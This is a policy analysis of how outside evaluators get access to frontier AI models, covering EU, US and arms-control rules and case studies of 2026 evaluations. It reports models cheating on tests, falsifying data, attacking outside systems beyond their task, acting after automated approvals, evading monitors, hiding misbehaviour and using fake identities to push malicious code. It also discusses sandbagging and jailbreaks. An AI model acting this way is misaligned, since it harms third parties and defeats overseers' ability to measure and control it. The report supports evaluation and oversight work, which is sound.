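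Suppose a developer has tested its model and still thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the model has a dangerous capability the tests missed. The developer accepts a chance of no more than 3 per cent. If an outside evaluation that would detect half of such capabilities finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2.6 per cent (0.05 × 0.5 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95)). Without the evaluation, the chance remains 5 per cent, and the developer has to do more testing, add safeguards or hold the model back.

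Neither exemption covers a developer that has found a qualified evaluator but thinks its model is too dangerous to show. However, a developer could appoint an evaluator, give it poor access and claim to have met the requirement, and the specific duty to count the missing evaluation as uncertainty would not apply. Measure 4.1 partly closes this gap by requiring a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the assessment, including under-elicitation. If restricted access weakened the evaluation, the margin should be wider, so a developer that follows the Code can't treat a negative result from a restricted test as if it came from a full one.

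### The Commission's power to test models itself

The Code binds only developers that sign it, but Article 92 of the AI Act covers all general-purpose models under the Act. It lets the AI Office, after consulting a board of member states, evaluate a model to check whether its developer complies with the Act or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and may request access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that fails to provide access faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101.

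The EU AI Office can ask a developer for explanations before it demands access to a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists the power to evaluate models second, after the power to demand information. In a compliance case, the office may evaluate a model only if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It may also start a "structured dialogue" about the developer's internal tests and safeguards before it requests access. In these cases, good expert support can make access unnecessary if it answers the office's questions, but the office can still demand access if it doesn't. In an investigation of systemic risk, the office can evaluate a model without first finding the information insufficient.

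The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says the Commission can ask for model weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. The Commission can also request every level of access that the developer's employees have. Developers must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation, and the Commission can make them switch off logging that would record its tests.

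The regulation deals with security mainly through conditions on the experts. They must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper security throughout their appointment. The Commission checks their security arrangements before appointing them and can dismiss them if they fail to protect confidential information. Developers can object to an expert's independence or competence, but the Commission chooses. The second reading of the Code would work the same way in practice, with the danger of access leading to stricter conditions for the people who have it. But the regulation can't settle what the Code means, because it governs a public authority's investigations, not a developer's arrangements with private evaluators.

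The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, supported these broad powers in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It cited METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3, where METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance by the model. The institute also asked for an explicit right to test versions both with and without safety measures. Article 2 of the final regulation doesn't mention versions without safety measures, but the Commission could probably get them if a developer's employees can use them. If the developer never made a version that doesn't refuse requests, the Commission might have to ask for the weights or a fine-tuning interface and remove the refusals itself.

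The institute also wanted rules on how long evaluations last, with more time for models that pose systemic risk. Article 2 requires a deadline for providing access but sets no minimum period for using it. The Commission could specify a long period in its decision, but evaluators can't count on one.

These powers are very new. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including by requesting access. The regulation entered into force eight days later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. METR and SecureBio cannot demand access themselves and can use these powers only if the Commission appoints them as experts.

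### Rules that depend on the developer's consent

AEF-1, the standard that evaluators wrote for themselves, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. Charnock and colleagues quote it as requiring "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", so the required access depends on what is being evaluated. Like the Code, AEF-1 doesn't specify which methods of access each kind of evaluation requires. An evaluator can cite it when negotiating or refuse to work on worse terms, but a developer that hasn't agreed to it can ignore it.

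US federal policy also relies on agreement. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. Participating developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

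The order sets a maximum of 30 days, or about 21 business days, while the Code treats 20 business days as a minimum for most tests. This part of the order covers only cyber capabilities, so it gives government biologists no comparable arrangement. The order rules out using the framework to create a compulsory licence, and it creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government. Private evaluators get no access under the order.

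The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an article from a US policy organisation, criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and experienced staff, and don't depend on developers for money. If they tested the models, developers would find it harder to argue that outsiders can't handle the models safely. The proposal would take extra time and money, and the government would still make the final decision.

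The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary, so an auditor can't enforce the companies' promises in court.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is binding, but it concerns disclosure. Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could comply by disclosing that none did. The law may also help evaluators because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that knowingly published a false attestation on that subject would therefore take a legal risk.

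### Managed access in arms control

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member state can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. The inspected state must let the inspectors in, but because the site may hold legitimate secrets, the two sides negotiate how much the inspectors can see. This arrangement is called managed access.

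Part X of the convention's Verification Annex contains the rule closest to an exchange of access for support. The inspected state must allow as much access as it can, subject to its constitutional obligations on property rights and searches. It may protect its national security, but not as a way of hiding a violation. If it gives less than full access to places, activities or information, it must make every reasonable effort to provide other ways to clarify the concern that led to the inspection.

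The state may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to showing whether particular substances are present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all. If it covers something, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the object is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by partly lifting the cover. The inspectors' final report assesses how much access and cooperation they received.

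An AI developer under a similar rule could still withhold a helpful-only model, but it would have to offer another way to answer the evaluator's question, such as running the tests itself and handing over every transcript. The EU Code does not require developers to offer an alternative. Random selection would also be easy to apply to AI, for example to a developer's list of training runs.

The comparison with chemical weapons inspections is weaker when the secret and the danger are the same thing. A chemical plant can often hide a valuable production process and still let inspectors test for nerve agent, because the two are separate. With a helpful-only model, the evaluator needs to use the very thing the developer is afraid to share. Sampling can also show fairly directly whether a chemical is present at a particular place, while a model that fails a task might have succeeded if the evaluator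 had used a better method. A challenge inspection lasts no more than 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to extend it, which may be enough time to collect samples but isn't enough to build new AI tests.

No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody learned whether "every reasonable effort" would satisfy inspectors in a serious dispute.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has another form of managed access. Many states have accepted its Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear material and activities. Article 7 allows a state to request managed access for three purposes: to stop sensitive nuclear knowledge from spreading, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, and to protect commercial secrets. But the arrangements must still let the agency do what is necessary to give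 credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Article 7 gives commercial secrets more protection than the EU Code's security sentence does, because it recognises them as a reason for managing access. But it also protects the inspection better than the Chemical Weapons Convention's duty to make an effort, since a state could try hard to provide alternatives under the convention and still leave inspectors unsure. Under Article 7, restrictions may not prevent the agency from reaching a credible conclusion. For some other locations, the protocol has a rule more like the convention's, under which a state that can't provide access must make every reasonable effort to meet the agency's needs by other means.

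Nuclear inspectors have advantages that AI evaluators lack. Nuclear work tends to leave physical traces, and inspectors can swab a surface and have a laboratory test the sample for microscopic particles of uranium. A state may find it very hard to clean a building well enough to remove them. A model leaves no such trace outside the developer's systems, and the developer controls which version evaluators see. Inspectors can also compare what they find with states' formal declarations of their nuclear material, while no comparable inventory exists for model versions and capabilities.

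Powerful states have still negotiated exceptions. The United States, for example, accepted the protocol but excluded activities of direct national security significance. Governments could seek similar exceptions for AI if they came to treat the most capable models as military assets.

### Limited scope in financial auditing

Financial auditors have rules for when a company keeps evidence from them. Under ISA 705, the international standard on modified opinions, being unable to perform a procedure doesn't count as a limit on the audit if the auditor can get enough evidence from other procedures. If management has imposed a restriction that is likely to affect the opinion, the auditor must ask it to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor normally takes the matter to the people who oversee management, such as the board.

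If the evidence is still insufficient, the auditor has to decide how serious and widespread the undetected errors could be. If they could be material but not pervasive, it gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for the part it couldn't check. If they could be both material and pervasive, it withdraws where it can, or issues a disclaimer, which gives no opinion on the accounts.

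Casper and colleagues ask AI evaluators to disclose their level of access, but auditors go further by changing the conclusion itself. AI evaluators could adopt the same scale:

| What the evaluator lacked | Effect on the evidence | Conclusion it could give |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities, but it had time to run each test hundreds of times | Little, because repeated runs answered the question | An ordinary conclusion |
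| Fine-tuning, when the developer claimed to have removed some dangerous knowledge | It couldn't check that claim, but its other results stand | A conclusion that excludes the claim |
| A helpful-only version, when the ordinary model refused every biology task | It learned almost nothing about the model's biological abilities | No conclusion about those abilities |

Auditing standards also limit how far help from the company can replace the auditor's own work. Under ISA 580, written statements from management are necessary evidence, but they aren't sufficient alone for any matter they cover. By that standard, an attestation could support an evaluator's conclusion but could not be the only evidence for it. ISA 610 allows a company's internal auditors to assist the external auditor directly in some countries, but not with procedures that require significant judgement. The external auditor must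 supervise them and check some of their work against the original evidence. The United Kingdom forbids such assistance. A rule like ISA 610 for AI would let a developer's engineers run fixed tests under supervision, but the evaluator would choose the tests and interpret surprising results.

Auditors can work this way because they have more power and better outside evidence than AI evaluators. In the United Kingdom, company law gives them access to the accounts at all times and makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly mislead them. They can also ask a company's bank to confirm how much money it has, while evaluators have no comparable outside source for an unreleased model. Accounts cover a fixed period and follow detailed standards, so auditors largely agree on what counts as an error. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have not agreed on how much testing is enough.

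A disclaimer of opinion can also hurt a company badly, because lenders, investors and stock exchanges rely on audited accounts. If an AI evaluator declined to reach a conclusion about a model, no comparable group would automatically react, and the developer could still release the model in most countries.

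## How have companies restricted access to their most dangerous models?

Few rules yet require developers to let outsiders test a model before release, so developers mostly set the terms of each evaluation. These terms were sometimes restrictive well before companies began withholding models they considered dangerous. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A year earlier, Google had given outside groups access to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks and let them turn its safety filters down or off.

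Anthropic gave government researchers much deeper access when it wanted them to test its safeguards. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that, in September 2025, Anthropic said it had given them models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information. The researchers also worked with early safeguards and data from the filters, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to what they found.

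### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of its hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), external groups, including government organisations, still tested the model for risks from cyberattacks, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. Anthropic used their results in its own risk assessment.

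Anthropic also had a helpful-only version, but its published results come from the protected version unless it says otherwise. Anthropic's staff started using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour internal review of the model's alignment.

UK AISI tested at least two versions of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the newer one completed a simulated network attack called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. This was only a month after the model's launch, and its name hadn't changed. If UK AISI had tested only the first version, it would have missed the improvement.

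UK AISI capped some of its tests at 2.5 million tokens to compare models fairly, but used up to 100 million in others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that UK AISI also tested whether the model would sabotage work.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 before UK AISI could properly test the model's final safeguards. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with them and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. This is true of the final safeguards but overstated for the model as a whole, which other outsiders had tested. Testing a fix takes less time than a full evaluation, so a short delay might have been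 enough to establish whether this one worked.

METR had better terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High (one level below Critical) for cyber risks and for biological and chemical risks. METR could use the final version and a helpful-only version through an interface, and could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also gave METR a set-up guide, answers to a questionnaire and reports of incidents inside the company.

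Even so, METR could not measure the model's abilities reliably because the model cheated so often. Counting cheating as failure gave an estimated time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered neither estimate robust. It instead concluded from other benchmark scores provided by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

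Expert support therefore helped METR reach a conclusion it could not have reached through hands-on access alone, but METR needed that access to discover that its measurement was unreliable.

Some of the incident reports described the model trying to make another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed such behaviour, but warned that a later model with a cleaner record might just have learned to avoid detection. It said that a traditional evaluation before release could not determine whether this had happened, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

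Apollo Research also had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo found that the model said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. That result is hard to interpret, because OpenAI later reported that Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought. METR, another private evaluator, did have that access.

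### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by UK AISI, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular and four private red-teaming organisations, which try to get past a model's safeguards.

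UK AISI tested whether Astra would attack systems outside its assigned task. It gave the model difficult hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated every response from the outside world, so Astra could not reach a real system. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers, filters that normally catch such activity.

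UK AISI could read Astra's raw reasoning, which showed how the model justified its actions. Astra often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, even when its reasoning identified them as automated.

UK AISI had less success in assessing whether people could monitor Astra. It found that the model had become much better at controlling what appeared in its chain of thought, but the institute had limited testing time and could not complete the tests in which Astra would act as an agent. It therefore made no claim about whether Astra could evade monitors. Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own tests, in which Astra sometimes evaded them when told to try.

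Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its reasoning for two of them. OpenAI allowed a high volume of queries, so Apollo could run one test 10,000 times. Astra falsified data in 17 of those runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of Apollo's samples. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

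SecureBio had four business days for testing, but unusually good access. It received a helpful-only version and ran its capability tests with OpenAI's filters off, then used two protected versions to test the safeguards. On six tasks that involved rebuilding biological AI tools from published papers, the helpful-only version reached 83 per cent of the original tools' performance, compared with 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A protected version refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent.

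The four red-teaming organisations used a testing interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak severe enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's internal red team, which could also consult the model's reasoning and the company's safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks. OpenAI then added protections against them. The comparison suggests that deeper access helps, but the internal team also used a lot of computing power, and the outside organisations may have tested the system after some of the fixes.

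For its most dangerous model, OpenAI was willing to switch off filters, provide a helpful-only version and show the model's raw reasoning to some evaluators, but evaluators were often limited more by the time they had for testing than by the access they were given.

### Shared interfaces

In July 2026, evaluators complained that they couldn't make full use of the access they had. Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some had only days instead of weeks, and that researchers often shared a single interface with a usage cap.

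Suppose five evaluators equally share an interface that handles a million tokens a minute, and one attempt at a hacking task takes 50 million tokens. Each evaluator needs more than four hours per attempt and can finish 28 in five days of continuous running. If all 28 fail, the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the model's success rate is below about 10 per cent. With the whole interface to itself, it could finish 144 attempts, and if they all failed, the upper bound would fall to about 2 per cent.

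A cap improves security somewhat by slowing anyone trying to copy a model by collecting its answers. But a developer could give each vetted evaluator a separate interface with its own cap and logs. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testing periods are short and interfaces are limited because access is voluntary.

### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting UK AISI test it first. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing, and similar US organisations did have access. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also reports that Anthropic refused the institute access.

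Anthropic has not confirmed why it withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. The US government had temporarily stopped foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models in June, and at launch only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times report, some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to exclude the institute, but nobody has confirmed this. Ticong points out that Anthropic had let UK AISI test the previous model, Mythos 5, although that model was also restricted to selected US organisations.

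UK AISI could still examine Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of the same underlying model. But its safeguards block some of the sensitive work that vetted researchers can do with Mythos 5.1, so testing it could miss some of the model's capabilities.

The refusal may not be an isolated case. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports from 25 September that UK AISI would not be able to test new models from either company. Weeks earlier, the British government had pointed to the institute's work on Astra as evidence of close cooperation with developers.

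### The terms compared

The table brings together the main terms of access in these cases.

| Model | Outside evaluator | Access and help | Time and other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo, UK AISI | Access before release | Less than a week |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April–May 2026) | UK AISI | At least two successive versions; up to 100 million tokens in some experiments | Lower token cap in tests that compared models |
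| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | UK AISI | Access before release | No proper test of the final safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Final and helpful-only versions, raw reasoning, set-up guide, questionnaire answers and incident reports | OpenAI had to approve the published findings |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | UK AISI | Raw reasoning; cyber classifiers off | Limited time; some monitoring tests unfinished |
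| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo | Near-final version and a high volume of queries | Three days, with reasoning visible for two |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Helpful-only version; filters off for capability tests; two protected versions | Four business days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | Tests of offensive hacking | No public internet connection |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four red-teaming organisations | Feedback on which safeguards blocked a request | Access through a testing interface |
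| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | UK AISI | None before release | Similar US organisations had access |

The cases don't show access steadily shrinking as models become more dangerous. Astra's evaluators saw more than many evaluators of earlier models had, while UK AISI lost all access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. The cases also don't cover every evaluator or developer, and companies may have agreed to terms they haven't published.

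### When models under test reached real systems

The strongest recent argument for restricting access is that models have attacked outside systems during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations, including tests run with Irregular.

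UK AISI had a similar problem with Mythos 5. In August, it reported 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In one run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented identities to win over the person who approved changes. That person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

The result shows how easily such a test can go wrong, but not how the models behave in ordinary use, because UK AISI had deliberately connected them to the internet and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards. Unauthorised actions occurred in about 8 per cent of runs. If each run independently carried that risk, an evaluation of only 50 runs would have a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one unauthorised action.

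Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations on 23 July, a week before it disclosed the three breaches. It also tightened containment and monitoring. It later said failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour contributed to the UK AISI incident.

### Exclusion or containment?

A temporary halt is reasonable when a developer has just learned that its tests may endanger outsiders. Each evaluator uses its own set-up, which the developer may be unable to inspect or correct quickly. Vetting evaluators doesn't remove the danger, since even an honest and careful person can run a test in which the model attacks someone else. Allowing fewer tests makes that less likely.

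But OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began in a developer's own test. A company that keeps outsiders away but continues running similar tests itself reduces the number of tests without necessarily making each one safer. The incidents had more to do with what a model could reach and which safeguards were off than with who employed the evaluator. They are a reason to improve containment everywhere and to pause any cyber test whose containment is in doubt, but they don't show that outside evaluators are inherently more dangerous than a developer's staff.

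A developer's advice can be less cautious than an evaluator's own approach. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that building a harder hacking test responsibly would mean buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. One leading AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

OpenAI and its evaluators have since shown several ways to contain tests without ending them. Irregular tested Astra in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with no connection to the public internet. UK AISI simulated the outside world for its tests. OpenAI isolated its own systems more strictly and encrypted saved versions of Astra. It also monitored every use of the model with tools, with alerts to staff who could stop that use.

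Stronger containment can make a test less realistic. Astra often considered that UK AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in it. UK AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's actions. If Astra attacked outside targets only when it had identified them as fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. An isolated network of real software avoids some of this problem, but it can't reproduce the whole internet.

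Some tests may need web access, but they also need close supervision. When OpenAI tested whether its model Astra could attack a browser and an operating system, it gave the model web access and had experts supervise it. OpenAI could let outside evaluators work under the same conditions.

More access can also make such tests safer. UK AISI planned to watch for dangerous behaviour during cyber evaluations by reading summaries of a model's reasoning. But with Astra, up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing in long simulated hacking tasks. Evaluators who can't follow a model's reasoning have less chance of stopping a dangerous action. A developer that withholds the raw reasoning for security reasons may therefore increase the risk of an attack on somebody else.

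The incidents are also a poor reason to restrict tests in other fields. A biology evaluation made up of written questions can run without an internet connection, so a breach during a hacking test is weak evidence about whether the biology evaluation is safe.

Outside tests also produced information that Anthropic needed. In later simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. XenoSpectrum is a minor site, so its account should be treated with caution, but the dispute matters because only the first explanation would mean the models had become safer. Excluding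 UK AISI makes it harder to determine which explanation is correct.

### Do private evaluators get less than government institutes?

Government institutes have sometimes had deeper access, especially to safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic gave government researchers much more than an ordinary testing interface. But UK AISI, like Apollo, had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5, and it also ran short of time with Astra.

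Some private evaluators have had very good access terms. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, use a helpful-only version and learn about internal incidents. Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI can see more of those companies than most outsiders ever have. Apollo's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol were worse than METR's, so differences between two private organisations can matter as much as differences between private and public ones.

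An evaluator's nationality may now matter more than whether it is a government body or has a long testing record. UK AISI, a government body with a long record of testing dangerous models, had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, while similar US organisations did. The evidence is too patchy to rank these factors in general, particularly because governments can keep their access terms and findings secret.

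### Has a developer offered support as compensation?

No developer in these cases has publicly offered expert support to make up for access it withheld on security grounds. Companies have usually provided help alongside access. METR had three weeks to test GPT-5 in addition to OpenAI's assurances about it, and it received the guide and questionnaire answers for GPT-5.6 Sol together with the model.

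The outside review of OpenAI's worst-case tests on gpt-oss comes closest to offering evaluators expert support instead of access, but OpenAI's stated reason for the arrangement was the cost and difficulty of the training, not security.

With GPT-5.5, the public got OpenAI's assurance about the final safeguards instead of a proper test by UK AISI. OpenAI didn't claim that this was a fair exchange, and announcing that a fix works doesn't help an evaluator check it. With Mythos 5.1, none of the reports mentions an offer to run UK AISI's tests, share transcripts or answer its questions.

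Companies may have privately offered evaluators expert support in place of access, since confidentiality agreements cover much of this work. But without a published example, nobody outside the companies can judge whether such support has ever made up for the lost access.
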